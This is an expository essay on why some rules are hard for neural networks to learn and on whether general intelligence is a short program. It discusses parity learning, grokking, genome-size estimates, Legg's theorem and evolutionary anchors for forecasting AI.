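The experiment covers one task and one way of penalizing weights, and Shaw and colleagues did not try many starting points. The result is also compatible with Zhou and colleagues' conjecture, since the ALTA program repeats the same step in layer after layer and RASP-L has no such loops. But it refutes the stronger claim that training always finds a short solution that the network can represent and the objective favors.

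### What predicts difficulty better than length

For hidden parities, the number of relevant bits is a good guide to how long training takes. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network to learn the parity of $k$ hidden bits among $n$, with $n$ up to 30 and $k$ up to 4. With a suitable learning rate, every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, which is close to the theoretical limit for algorithms that see only averages over the data.

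For most of the training the error stayed near 50%, and then it dropped suddenly. Two results suggest that this was not random search, although the sudden drop looks like a lucky hit. With random search, some runs would finish very early, but none did in a million runs. A wider network would also help, as running more searches at once does, but beyond some width it made no difference.

What actually happened was steady progress that the error didn't show. Take a single neuron that adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the label is the product of the $k$ relevant bits, and start with all weights equal to 1. Apart from its sign, the gradient for weight $i$ is then

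$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{label} \cdot x_i \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{sum} \ge 0)\,\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the sum of the inputs is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If bit $i$ is relevant, it cancels out of the label and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. Otherwise it joins the label and makes a product of $k+1$ bits. Products of fewer bits are more closely related to the sign of the sum, so the relevant weights get larger gradients.

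With 101 inputs and two relevant bits, the gradients are about 0.04 for the relevant weights and 0.0004 for the others. With four relevant bits, they shrink to about 0.0004 and 0.00001. Detecting a signal a hundred times weaker takes about ten thousand times as many examples.

When the relevant bits are scattered, describing their positions also takes longer the more of them there are, so program length and the number of relevant bits give similar predictions. The predictions differ when the positions follow a pattern. "The parity of the first ten bits" is a short description, whereas naming ten scattered positions out of 101 takes about 44 bits. But an ordinary fully connected network draws its starting weights for every input from the same random distribution, so the order of the inputs makes no difference on average, and the two rules are equally hard for it to learn.

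*Average sensitivity* is a measure that applies to any rule on bits. It is the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer, averaged over all inputs:

$$s(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\#\{i : f(x) \ne f(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ flipped})\}\,\right]$$

| Rule on 101 bits | Extra bits to name positions | Relevant bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bits are 1 | None | 101 | Almost 0 |
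| Most bits are 1 | None | 101 | About 8 |
| Parity of the first ten bits | A few | 10 | 10 |
| Parity of ten scattered bits | About 44 | 10 | 10 |
| Parity of all bits | None | 101 | 101 |

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 why highly sensitive rules are hard for transformers. A transformer combines its inputs largely by averaging, so changing one bit in a long string has little effect unless later layers magnify it. Small errors in the weights get magnified too, so the weights must be exactly right. The solutions are therefore isolated among the possible settings, and gradient descent easily misses them. This would explain why transformers can extend majority rules to longer inputs but not parity, although both rules are short and depend on every bit.

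Sensitivity doesn't explain every failure. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes a second rule that transformers fail to extend, which requires the last symbol other than *e* to be *b*. This rule has low sensitivity because changing a symbol early in a random string almost never affects the answer. C-RASP predicts the failures on both this rule and parity because it cannot express either one, even with some added operations on positions.

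Physicists study a related property called *local entropy*, which measures how many other solutions lie close to a given one. According to *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026), rare regions with high local entropy affect which solutions an algorithm can reach. A solution surrounded by many others is a larger target than an isolated one, whatever their description lengths.

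Abbe and colleagues' measure, *globality*, is the smallest number of input symbols that, together with a count of how often each symbol occurs, carry some usable information about the answer. It is large for the parity of a scattered half of the bits but zero for the parity of all the bits, because the total number of 1s determines the answer. Abbe and colleagues expected that some ordinary transformer could learn full parity, since its first layer can average all the inputs. That prediction is about inputs of the same length as in training. Longer strings are harder because the network has to tell odd totals from even ones among numbers that did not occur in training.

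Difficulty can also be measured without any theory. Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, count the gradient steps needed to reach a chosen accuracy with 99% confidence, including failed runs. If a run of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $P$, the total is

$$t \cdot \frac{\log 0.01}{\log(1-P)}$$

For example, if a tenth of runs succeed within 1,000 steps, the measure comes to about 44,000 steps. In tests of 11 models on five datasets, a single run was enough for modest accuracy targets, but many short runs worked better near the limit of what a model could reach. The same problem could be easy for one model and hard for another. This measure comes closest to search cost, but calculating it requires running the search.

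### Why a network may switch to a simpler rule late

A network sometimes memorizes its training examples first and starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it *grokking*. Barak and colleagues also saw it when they trained networks to find hidden parities from small sets of examples. They used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step.

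Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. A network can contain two circuits, or groups of weights that work together, one that memorizes and one that computes the general rule. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but it requires larger weights for every additional example, while the rule requires the same weights however many examples there are. If memorizing takes one unit of weight size per example and the rule takes 500 in total, weight decay, which penalizes large weights, favors memorizing with 300 examples and the rule with 5,000. In the second case, the network gradually shifts from memorizing to the rule, so accuracy on new examples rises late. Varma and colleagues also predicted and confirmed that a network that had learned the rule would go back to memorizing after further training on a much smaller set.

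Grokking is evidence that training can replace a solution with large weights with one that has smaller weights, even after the training error has reached zero. However, small weights are not the same as a short description. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments by Abudy and colleagues (2025) in which penalties on weight size pushed recurrent networks away from perfect solutions to algorithmic tasks, whereas a penalty on description length did not. The general circuit also has to begin forming before weight decay can favor it. The gradient provided that start in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, but apparently not in Shaw and colleagues'.

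### Intermediate steps and curricula

A network that cannot learn a rule in one go may learn it easily if it writes out intermediate steps. Zhou and colleagues labeled each bit with a letter and trained transformers to write the letter of every 1, followed by a sign for the running parity. For the string 00110, labeled *a* to *e*, the correct output is "+ c − d +". Some of the networks trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfect on 50-bit strings, as were all of those trained on strings of up to 40 bits.

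Each new sign depends only on the previous sign and on whether there is another 1, so the number of relevant items stays small however long the string is. The difficulties of the steps add instead of multiplying, as in Solomonoff's training sequences.

The steps have to suit the network. To find the most frequent item, Zhou and colleagues tried written steps that seem natural to people but have no short RASP-L program. Training slowed and accuracy on longer inputs fell, even for the final answer. Writing the last digit first helped with addition, because each carry then depends on the digit just written. If the digits also had position labels, most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even when the carries ran the whole length. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) applies this idea to algorithms in general by having a transformer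 write out the successive states of a Turing machine. Each state is nearly a copy of the one before, and transformers copy well.

Different training examples for the same task can also help. When the leading digit came first, networks failed on additions with long carries. Two random numbers rarely produce a long carry, so a rule that looks only a few digits ahead fits nearly all the examples. Zhou and colleagues instead chose a carry length and then picked numbers that produced it, and the networks began to extend this form of addition to longer numbers as well.

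A curriculum, which presents easier examples first, can do the same for hidden parities. Suppose that ten bits are relevant and each bit is 1 only 5% of the time. The parity is odd about 69% of the time when a given relevant bit is 1, and about 31% of the time when it is 0. For an irrelevant bit, the figure is about 33% in both cases. Simple averages are therefore enough to identify each relevant bit separately. Training can then move on to balanced inputs, where no single bit is correlated with the parity. Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel proved in 2023 that such curricula can greatly reduce the computation needed to learn parities by gradient descent.

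These forms of help differ in how much the trainer must already know. Whoever designed the written steps for parity had to know the algorithm, and the steps contain most of it. To build a curriculum of mostly-zero strings, the trainer only needs to know that the target is a parity, not which bits matter. Nobody can write out the steps of an undiscovered algorithm, but it may be possible to find easier versions of the problem.

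## Is general intelligence a short program, and would that bring it sooner?

Gradient descent can only adjust the weights of the network it trains, but researchers can replace the whole learning method. Some forecasters believe that a far better method is simple enough for a few people to write down, and that finding it would change AI abruptly. Even if the program is as short as they think, they may be wrong about when someone will find it.

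### The argument from simple principles

In discussing the "intelligibility of intelligence", Salamon and colleagues consider whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from a few general principles, as in physics, or have to combine many special-case solutions. They argue that the more these algorithms follow from principles, the more we should expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and to improve suddenly once it passes the human level. If intelligence requires many special-case solutions, progress should be gradual, because researchers have to find them one at a time or copy them from the brain.

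Salamon and colleagues cite John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, as an example of the first view. He said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming after the breakthroughs. They interpret this as a belief in a compact theory. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and presents it as an admission that McCarthy's original goal was out of reach. Both readings could be right, since a theory that fits on a few pages may still take several great scientists to discover.

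McCarthy's forecasts changed much more than his belief in a theory did. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites Hans Moravec's account that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In his lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) was still sure that people would reach human-level AI. He thought it would most likely need "fundamental new ideas", and his forecast was now "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

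In a 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, predicted that the source code for artificial general intelligence would be "a few tens of thousands of lines". The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million. Carmack concluded that one person could write the program. He thought the field was about half a dozen insights away, and gave a 60% chance of an AI that most people would recognize as intelligent by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2050.

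At a hundred lines a day, one person could type 30,000 lines in 300 days. Like Turing's estimate, this leaves out the work of discovering what to type. The date depends on how long the half dozen insights take, which can't be estimated from the number of lines. Carmack put his own chance of success at a couple of percent. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes him two years later working on unsolved fundamental problems, with a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick.

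Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made a longer case in 2025. He believes that the whole cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex has some 100 million similar units. Evolution has changed this design little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people have used it to learn to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes infers that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that today's language models lack it. He guesses that an AI built on it could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He thinks that once such an AI was clearly promising, it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence.

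Some readers objected that the brain looks messier than a language model, whose learning procedure takes about a page to describe, so the brain is odd evidence for something simpler. Another noted that several different network designs now perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. The designs could also all share a weakness, as Byrnes's theory would predict. He expected language models to remain research tools, comparable to a search engine, and never to become autonomous researchers. That has looked less likely since October 2026, when, by Anthropic's account, an internal Claude model found the core of a 3-SAT algorithm with no human input.

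### What the genome can and can't show

Carmack and Byrnes both rely on the size of the human genome. If DNA contains the instructions for building a brain, the brain's design can't be longer than the DNA. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this argument in 2010. The genome has about three billion base pairs, and each takes two bits because it is one of four chemical letters, so the total is about six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Because the genome is repetitive, Kurzweil estimated that it could be compressed to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of this to the brain and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. Carmack's figure for the brain's share is about 40 million bytes.

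Michael Nielsen makes a similar estimate in the appendix to his online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain, so Nielsen assumes half for the sake of argument, which leaves 125 million bits. At about one bit per letter of English, that is as much information as 25 million words, or thirty copies of the King James Bible. This number is a conditional complexity, because it measures how much information one would have to add to the plans for a chimpanzee's brain to get a human one, and AI researchers don't start with those plans.

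The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated in 2019 how much information it would take to list the brain's wiring. Identifying one of $10^{11}$ neurons takes about 37 bits, and the brain has about $10^{14}$ connections, so a list of where each one leads needs

$$37 \times 10^{14} = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

A complete wiring diagram of the human brain would take up some 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. DNA must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead. Zador calls this limit on the genome's capacity the *genomic bottleneck*.

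The biologist P. Z. Myers replied to Kurzweil that the genome is closer to data than to a program. The program, in his view, is development, in which proteins, cells and their surroundings interact to build the brain. You can't work out a brain from a list of protein sequences without knowing how the proteins fold and what they do to one another. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reconstruct the brain from its DNA, and had meant only to show that the brain's design is simpler than people think.

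In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, Myers's point is that DNA is short only relative to a cell that can read it, just as a Python script is short only relative to a Python interpreter. This weakens Kurzweil's bound less than it seems to, because yeast has much of the same cellular machinery, so little of what makes people intelligent is likely to be in that machinery. Someone could in principle write a program that contains the laws of chemistry, a description of a fertilized egg and the genome, and use it to simulate the growth of a brain. But the program would have to simulate every molecule of an embryo and then a childhood, because a newborn can't do science.

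A useful program would have to leave out the chemistry, so the genome's length sets no upper limit on the program's length. The program might be much shorter than 25 million bytes, since many genes that affect the brain are needed only to build it out of living cells. It might also be longer, if it has to specify structures that chemistry produces from brief instructions. A limit on running time can make the shortest description of any object longer.

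What the brain's share of the DNA describes also matters. Byrnes thinks the crucial part is a general learning algorithm. Zador emphasizes how much animals can do with little or no learning, and argues that evolution, not the individual's experience, found much of the structure that makes this possible. In 2024 he and his colleagues compressed the weights of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, using a smaller network to generate them. The reconstructed networks could perform nearly as well as the originals without further training. A short genome could therefore encode many inborn skills, so its length doesn't show that it mostly encodes one learning rule.

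Even Kurzweil's low figure of 25 million bytes is 200 million bits, and a blind search is already hopeless at a few hundred bits. These estimates show at most that people could write down and read a program for intelligence, not that such a program is easy to find.

### One principle or many tricks?

Salamon and colleagues contrast McCarthy's view with that of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compare the mind to a Swiss army knife. On this account, the mind is made up of many separate tools that evolved to handle the problems our ancestors faced. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, held a similar view. Nielsen quotes him as saying, "The trick is that there is no trick." Minsky pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures, and that many of them have been shown to do different jobs.

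Nielsen finds this unconvincing, because different regions could still develop from common principles, as the different motions of comets and planets follow from one law of gravity. He cites an experiment from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a map of neurons tuned to different orientations, much like the one in the visual cortex but less orderly. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. The tests measured only very crude vision, so they are limited evidence for a common learning rule.

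Salamon and colleagues propose another test. If intelligence follows from simple principles, evolution should be able to produce a smarter animal by adding copies of existing structures. If intelligence consists of special cases, no small change should help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book produces the second half. They report that brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. The correlation among people is only about 0.33 in the study they cite, so brain size accounts for about a tenth of the variation in their intelligence.

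Language models have since provided a better version of this test. OpenAI's GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 but almost the same design, and it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not. Its developers also trained it on much more text, so the gain didn't come from extra copies alone. But they didn't need a new trick for each task.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) collects three estimates that researchers have halved the computation needed for a given level of performance every six to eight months. Such steady progress looks like the result of many small improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that explanation against an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss. Together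 these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others they found in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

Much of the missing gain comes from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch from an older recurrent design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Suppose an old method's error falls as $C^{-0.05}$ with the amount of computation $C$, and a new method's as $C^{-0.06}$. The new method then needs only $C^{5/6}$ units of computation to reach the error that the old one reaches with $C$. That is a tenth of the computation for a job that took a million units, and a hundredth for one that took a trillion. MIT FutureTech's research summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the last decade's efficiency gains to changes of this kind.

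This favors a few principles over many tricks, at least for the cost of training language models. It also makes the principles harder to recognize. A researcher who tries a new method on one small machine may see hardly any benefit, even if the method would cut training costs a hundredfold on a large cluster. A method can therefore be short and easy to write but still expensive to test at the scale that would show its value.

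The *No Free Lunch* theorems show that every learning algorithm does equally well when its performance is averaged over all possible problems. They are sometimes cited as proof that there can't be a general principle of learning. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that this average treats every problem as equally likely, and nearly all of them have no pattern to learn. Solomonoff's method of prediction and AIXI avoid the theorems by giving more weight to problems with structure. Salamon and colleagues infer that a general intelligence can exist only if the world has regularities that many different tasks share. The theorems don't show how many such regularities exist or how long a program must be to exploit them.

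### Legg's theorem

A stronger mathematical argument against a short program comes from Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considered programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may take as much time and see as much of the sequence as it needs. He proved that if a predictor $p$ learns every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits, then

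$$K(p) \ge n - c$$

for some constant $c$. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long itself.

To prove this, take any predictor and construct the sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts:

$$x_{k+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_k)$$

For example, if the predictor first guesses 0 and then expects each bit to repeat, reversing its guesses gives 101010... The predictor gets every bit wrong, although the pattern is obvious. A program that prints such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is at most $c$ bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor were shorter than $n - c$ bits, the sequence it gets wrong would have a complexity below $n$, so it would be one of the sequences the predictor was supposed to learn.

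Legg also shows that this length is nearly sufficient. A predictor of about $n$ bits, plus a term that grows like $\log n$, can learn all of these sequences by running every program of up to $n$ bits and following one that agrees with the data so far. Most of the predictor's length is used to encode the number of those programs that keep producing output forever. The predictor needs this number to determine when to stop waiting for programs that are stuck.

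Short predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence repeats a random string of a million bits, a simple program can learn it by waiting for the repetition. Legg proves more generally that one fixed short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. Any sequence that requires a long predictor is therefore so slow to compute that nobody could ever produce much of it.

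That short predictor is no more practical than AIXI. After 100 bits, it may have to take about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps to guess the next one. If predictors have to be fast, the original argument applies again, because making a guess and reversing it takes hardly any longer than making the guess alone. Every fast, short predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is almost as fast and short to generate. A longer or slower predictor can succeed on that sequence, but it will fail on another.

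Legg's theorem therefore rules out a short program that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity. General intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't require that ability. A person would also fail to predict a sequence built to contradict their guesses, and we wouldn't call them unintelligent for it. The theorem leaves open whether a short, fast program can learn the patterns that occur in the world, which is the question that matters for forecasting.

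Legg also concludes that above some complexity, which he puts on the order of 1,000 bits, no fixed system of axioms can prove that any particular program learns to predict all sequences up to that level. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs and print the first predictor certified by one. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the theorem. Researchers searching for such a predictor would therefore have to rely on experiments. They could still use mathematics to find a less universal program and prove more modest results about it.

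### Which part of a language model is the algorithm?

Nielsen guessed that nobody would ever write an artificial intelligence in a thousand lines of code or fewer. Karpathy's script trains and runs a small GPT in 200 lines. Carmack said that GPT-3 and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, each took thousands of lines of code on top of much larger software frameworks. Whether these programs count against Nielsen's guess depends on what, besides this code, is counted as part of the algorithm.

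The weights of Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B take up 810 billion bytes at 16 bits each. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 128,000. Each token takes 17 bits to identify, so the training text comes to roughly 32 trillion bytes.

| | Human brain | LLaMa-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Short recipe | 25 to 40 million bytes of DNA, by Kurzweil's and Carmack's estimates | About 8,000 bytes for a minimal script, at 40 characters a line |
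| Full list of connections or weights | About 460 trillion bytes | 810 billion bytes |
| What the recipe also needs | A cell, a body and an upbringing | About 32 trillion bytes of text, software frameworks and a data center |

If "the algorithm" means the learning procedure, it is short, but it can't do anything useful without training text. The weights have a short description only for someone who already has that text and knows the random choices made in training. Describing AlphaZero's weights requires no outside text, because AlphaZero generated its own training data from the rules of a game.

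If "the algorithm" means whatever answers a user's question, then it is the trained network, which is a very long program. The network is also a general-purpose learner, because it can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights. This learner consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, which a much shorter program found by training the network on a large amount of human writing.

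The two views of intelligence can be reconciled, because a simple learning rule can learn a vast number of special tricks and store them in a model's weights. McCarthy could be right about the learning rule and Minsky about what it learns. Efficiency gains are also hard to attribute to one part. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that what people call algorithmic progress includes improvements in the training data, and calls the term a bit of a misnomer.

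Forecasters can reasonably take the internet's text as given, because every large developer can collect it. With that text as input, a short program for today's language models existed before anyone wrote it. The same could now be true of a much better learning method. But the text took people centuries to write, and a method that went beyond human knowledge would need information from other sources, such as experiments, games or proofs that a computer can check.

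### Does a short program mean an early discovery?

Suppose that a short, fast program for general intelligence exists. Someone might argue that people would already have found it if it were easy to find. A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Imagine a forecaster who gives even odds to two possibilities: an easy search, with a 5% chance of success each year, and a hard one, with a 0.5% chance. After sixty years without success, the probability that the search is easy has fallen to

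$$\frac{0.95^{60}}{0.95^{60} + 0.995^{60}} \approx 0.06$$

The calculation assumes that the chance of success stays the same each year. That is a poor assumption for AI, because researchers now have far more computing power, more colleagues and help from AI systems. For example, a method that needs a large network to show its value would have looked useless in 1980.

Byrnes answers the argument with examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof was found with AI in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann stated the problem. These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time and that a new kind of searcher can make a discovery more or less likely. They aren't evidence for an early date over a late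 one. Byrnes doesn't claim that they are, and in 2025 he estimated that his new kind of AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

Salamon and colleagues' six predictions don't include a date either. They are about how human-level AI would arrive and what would happen afterwards, and most of them depend on more than the existence of a short, efficient program.

| Prediction | What it needs besides a short, efficient program |
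|---|---|
| Human-level AI comes from a conceptual breakthrough | Researchers find the principles before better hardware and accumulated tricks are enough |
| It comes without much warning | Incomplete or small versions do little that anyone would notice |
| Brain-inspired AI comes before a detailed copy of a human brain | The brain's principles are easier to discover than its details are to scan and simulate |
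| Superhuman AIs have a large advantage in designing better algorithms | Much better algorithms remain, and these AIs can find them far more cheaply than people can |
| Growth past the human level is sudden | More hardware makes the same program much more capable, and the hardware is available |
| People can understand intelligence well enough to build demonstrably safe AI | A short program is also easy to understand, including whatever it learns |

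The first four depend on search cost, because they compare how quickly different searchers would succeed or assume that nobody would see partial progress. Language models, for instance, have a short learning procedure, but anyone following them had plenty of warning because each larger model was visibly better than the one before.

Only the last two need no assumption about how hard the program is to find. If a short program gets much smarter when it runs on more computers, its owner can take it from human level to well beyond without discovering anything new, however long the program took to find. Sudden growth might also come from AIs that improve their own algorithms, but that depends on how hard those improvements are to find.

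People also need to have a short program before its length can help them understand it, and even then it helps less than they might expect. Turing's Manchester program and the hardest five-state machines are all short, yet working out what they will do is very difficult. Anyone can read Karpathy's whole script in an afternoon, but they won't find out from it what a large model trained by the same procedure has learned. Salamon and colleagues wanted AI designs transparent enough to be demonstrably safe, which would require the trained system to be understandable too.

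## How much search went into brains and into today's AI methods?

We can't tell from a program's length when someone will find it, so some forecasters have tried to measure directly how much search is needed. They can study two past searches, the evolution of the human brain and AI researchers' development of the methods behind today's language models.

### The evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, which Cotra associates with economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%. It compares this with several biological quantities. The largest, the *evolution anchor*, is the number of operations (such as additions and multiplications) that all animal nervous systems have performed since neurons appeared. If each animal's life is a test of its genome, the anchor measures the part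 of that test that happens in its nervous system.

Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. For most of that time, the typical animal was tiny, so she uses nematode worms as the model. Between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ of them are alive today, and she assumes an average population of $10^{21}$. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she allows each worm 10,000 operations a second. The total is

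$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ operations}$$

The arithmetic is right. Six hundred million years is closer to $2 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, but a factor of two is small next to the hundredfold uncertainty in the number of worms. Counting large animals changes the total little. By Cotra's estimate, today's roughly seven billion human brains perform about as many operations as all the nematodes, but people have existed for only a tiny part of the period.

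A supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second would need about three quadrillion years to match the evolution anchor. Training LLaMa-3.1-405B took about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is nearly three quadrillion times fewer than the evolution anchor.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar estimate from insects. They assumed $10^{25}$ neurons over a billion years and calculated that simulating them all within one year would take $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations a second. The low end appears to be a mistake, because their crudest neuron model takes about one operation per neuron per second, which gives $10^{34}$. With that correction, the total for the year is about $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ operations, and Cotra's figure is just below this range.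 The range is wide because it is not known how much detail of each neuron matters.

Neither estimate includes the animals' bodies or surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple artificial environment would probably be enough, but if a simulation had to reproduce the physical world exactly, it would require far more computation than is feasible.

Evolution was certainly not a blind search, because natural selection favored small improvements and the search didn't have to start again with every animal. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's rough estimate that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have ever lived. That many random attempts would be enough to find a particular program of 100 to 133 bits, while the human genome has about six billion bits. Although many other genomes would have done as well, Baum concluded that evolution could not have relied on brute force.

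### Would evolution succeed again?

The evolution anchor is the amount of computation used in one attempt, on a planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence. To get the expected computation for a search, we divide this amount by the probability of success. If one in a thousand planets with life produces human-level intelligence, the expected computation is $10^{44}$ operations. In a case Shulman and Bostrom call Hard Intelligence, only one in $10^{1000}$ does, and the expected computation is $10^{1041}$ operations.

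Evolution's success on Earth doesn't by itself rule out this case, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where evolution worked, however rare such planets are. This is an *observation selection effect*, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for it.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also give more weight to hypotheses on which more people like you exist. Tails is then a hundred times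 more likely than heads before you learn your room number, and learning it cancels that advantage, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

When applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds against Hard Intelligence by about $10^{1000}$, which would overwhelm any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion drawn from so little observation. Under the self-sampling assumption, our own existence favors neither side, so we need evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee we would observe.

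One source of such evidence is *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved complex memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on other branches. Our existence required our own ancestors to become intelligent, but it didn't require octopuses to, so getting from a worm's nervous system to an octopus's probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

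There could still have been luck before or after that stretch. In slides on the same question, Shulman lists two ways human intelligence could still be hard to evolve. The step from a crow's or chimpanzee's abilities to ours may be very improbable, or the shared ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. All the intelligent animals inherited neurons from that ancestor, so we can't infer how unlikely neurons were from the fact that intelligence evolved repeatedly among its descendants.

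The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Call a step *hard* if it would take longer on average than the whole period during which a planet can support life. When $n$ such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that succeed within their habitable period $t_0$, the share that succeed by time $t_e$ is therefore

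$$\left(\frac{t_e}{t_0}\right)^n$$

Human intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If evolving intelligence required seven hard steps, 21% of the planets where it evolved would reach it at least this early, which matches a figure that Shulman and Bostrom cite from the economist Robin Hanson. If it required a hundred, the share would be about one in five billion. The evidence therefore fits a handful of hard steps but not hundreds. The same model implies that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

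The timing doesn't show how hard any single step was. Suppose a thief must open several locks within an hour, and we hear only about thieves who succeed. Those thieves will have spent similar times on a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years. Even one step like the million-year lock would make the true amount of search far higher than $10^{41}$.

### Kosoy's conjecture

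Vanessa Kosoy argues in her post *Computation complexity of AGI design* that evolution may have been this lucky. She treats AI design as the optimization problem of finding the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence. She conjectures that the time this takes grows exponentially with the program's length.

Her reasons are analogies with NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. A fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all the others. A general intelligence would likewise be a "magic wand", since we could hand it every other problem, and complexity theory seems to rule out tools this powerful. Another example is Solomonoff's method of prediction. If each hypothesis may run for at most $T$ steps, testing them all in the obvious way takes about $T \cdot 2^T$ steps, but a device that solved NP-complete problems quickly would make this manageable.

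To explain how evolution succeeded, Kosoy proposes that human intelligence has two modules, an "easy" one that ordinary selection could improve and a "hard" one with a long description. In her account, the hard module appeared by pure luck, perhaps in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and selection then quickly adapted the rest of the brain to it. This fits the limit of one hard step since that time. If she is right, engineers could copy the hard module from the brain but could not feasibly design a better one.

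One commenter objected that exponential growth might not matter at the size needed for human-level AI, because people often solve NP-complete problems at practical sizes. Kosoy agreed that this was possible. Another commenter pointed out that a designer needs only a program that works, not the shortest one, so the search could be easy if many programs work.

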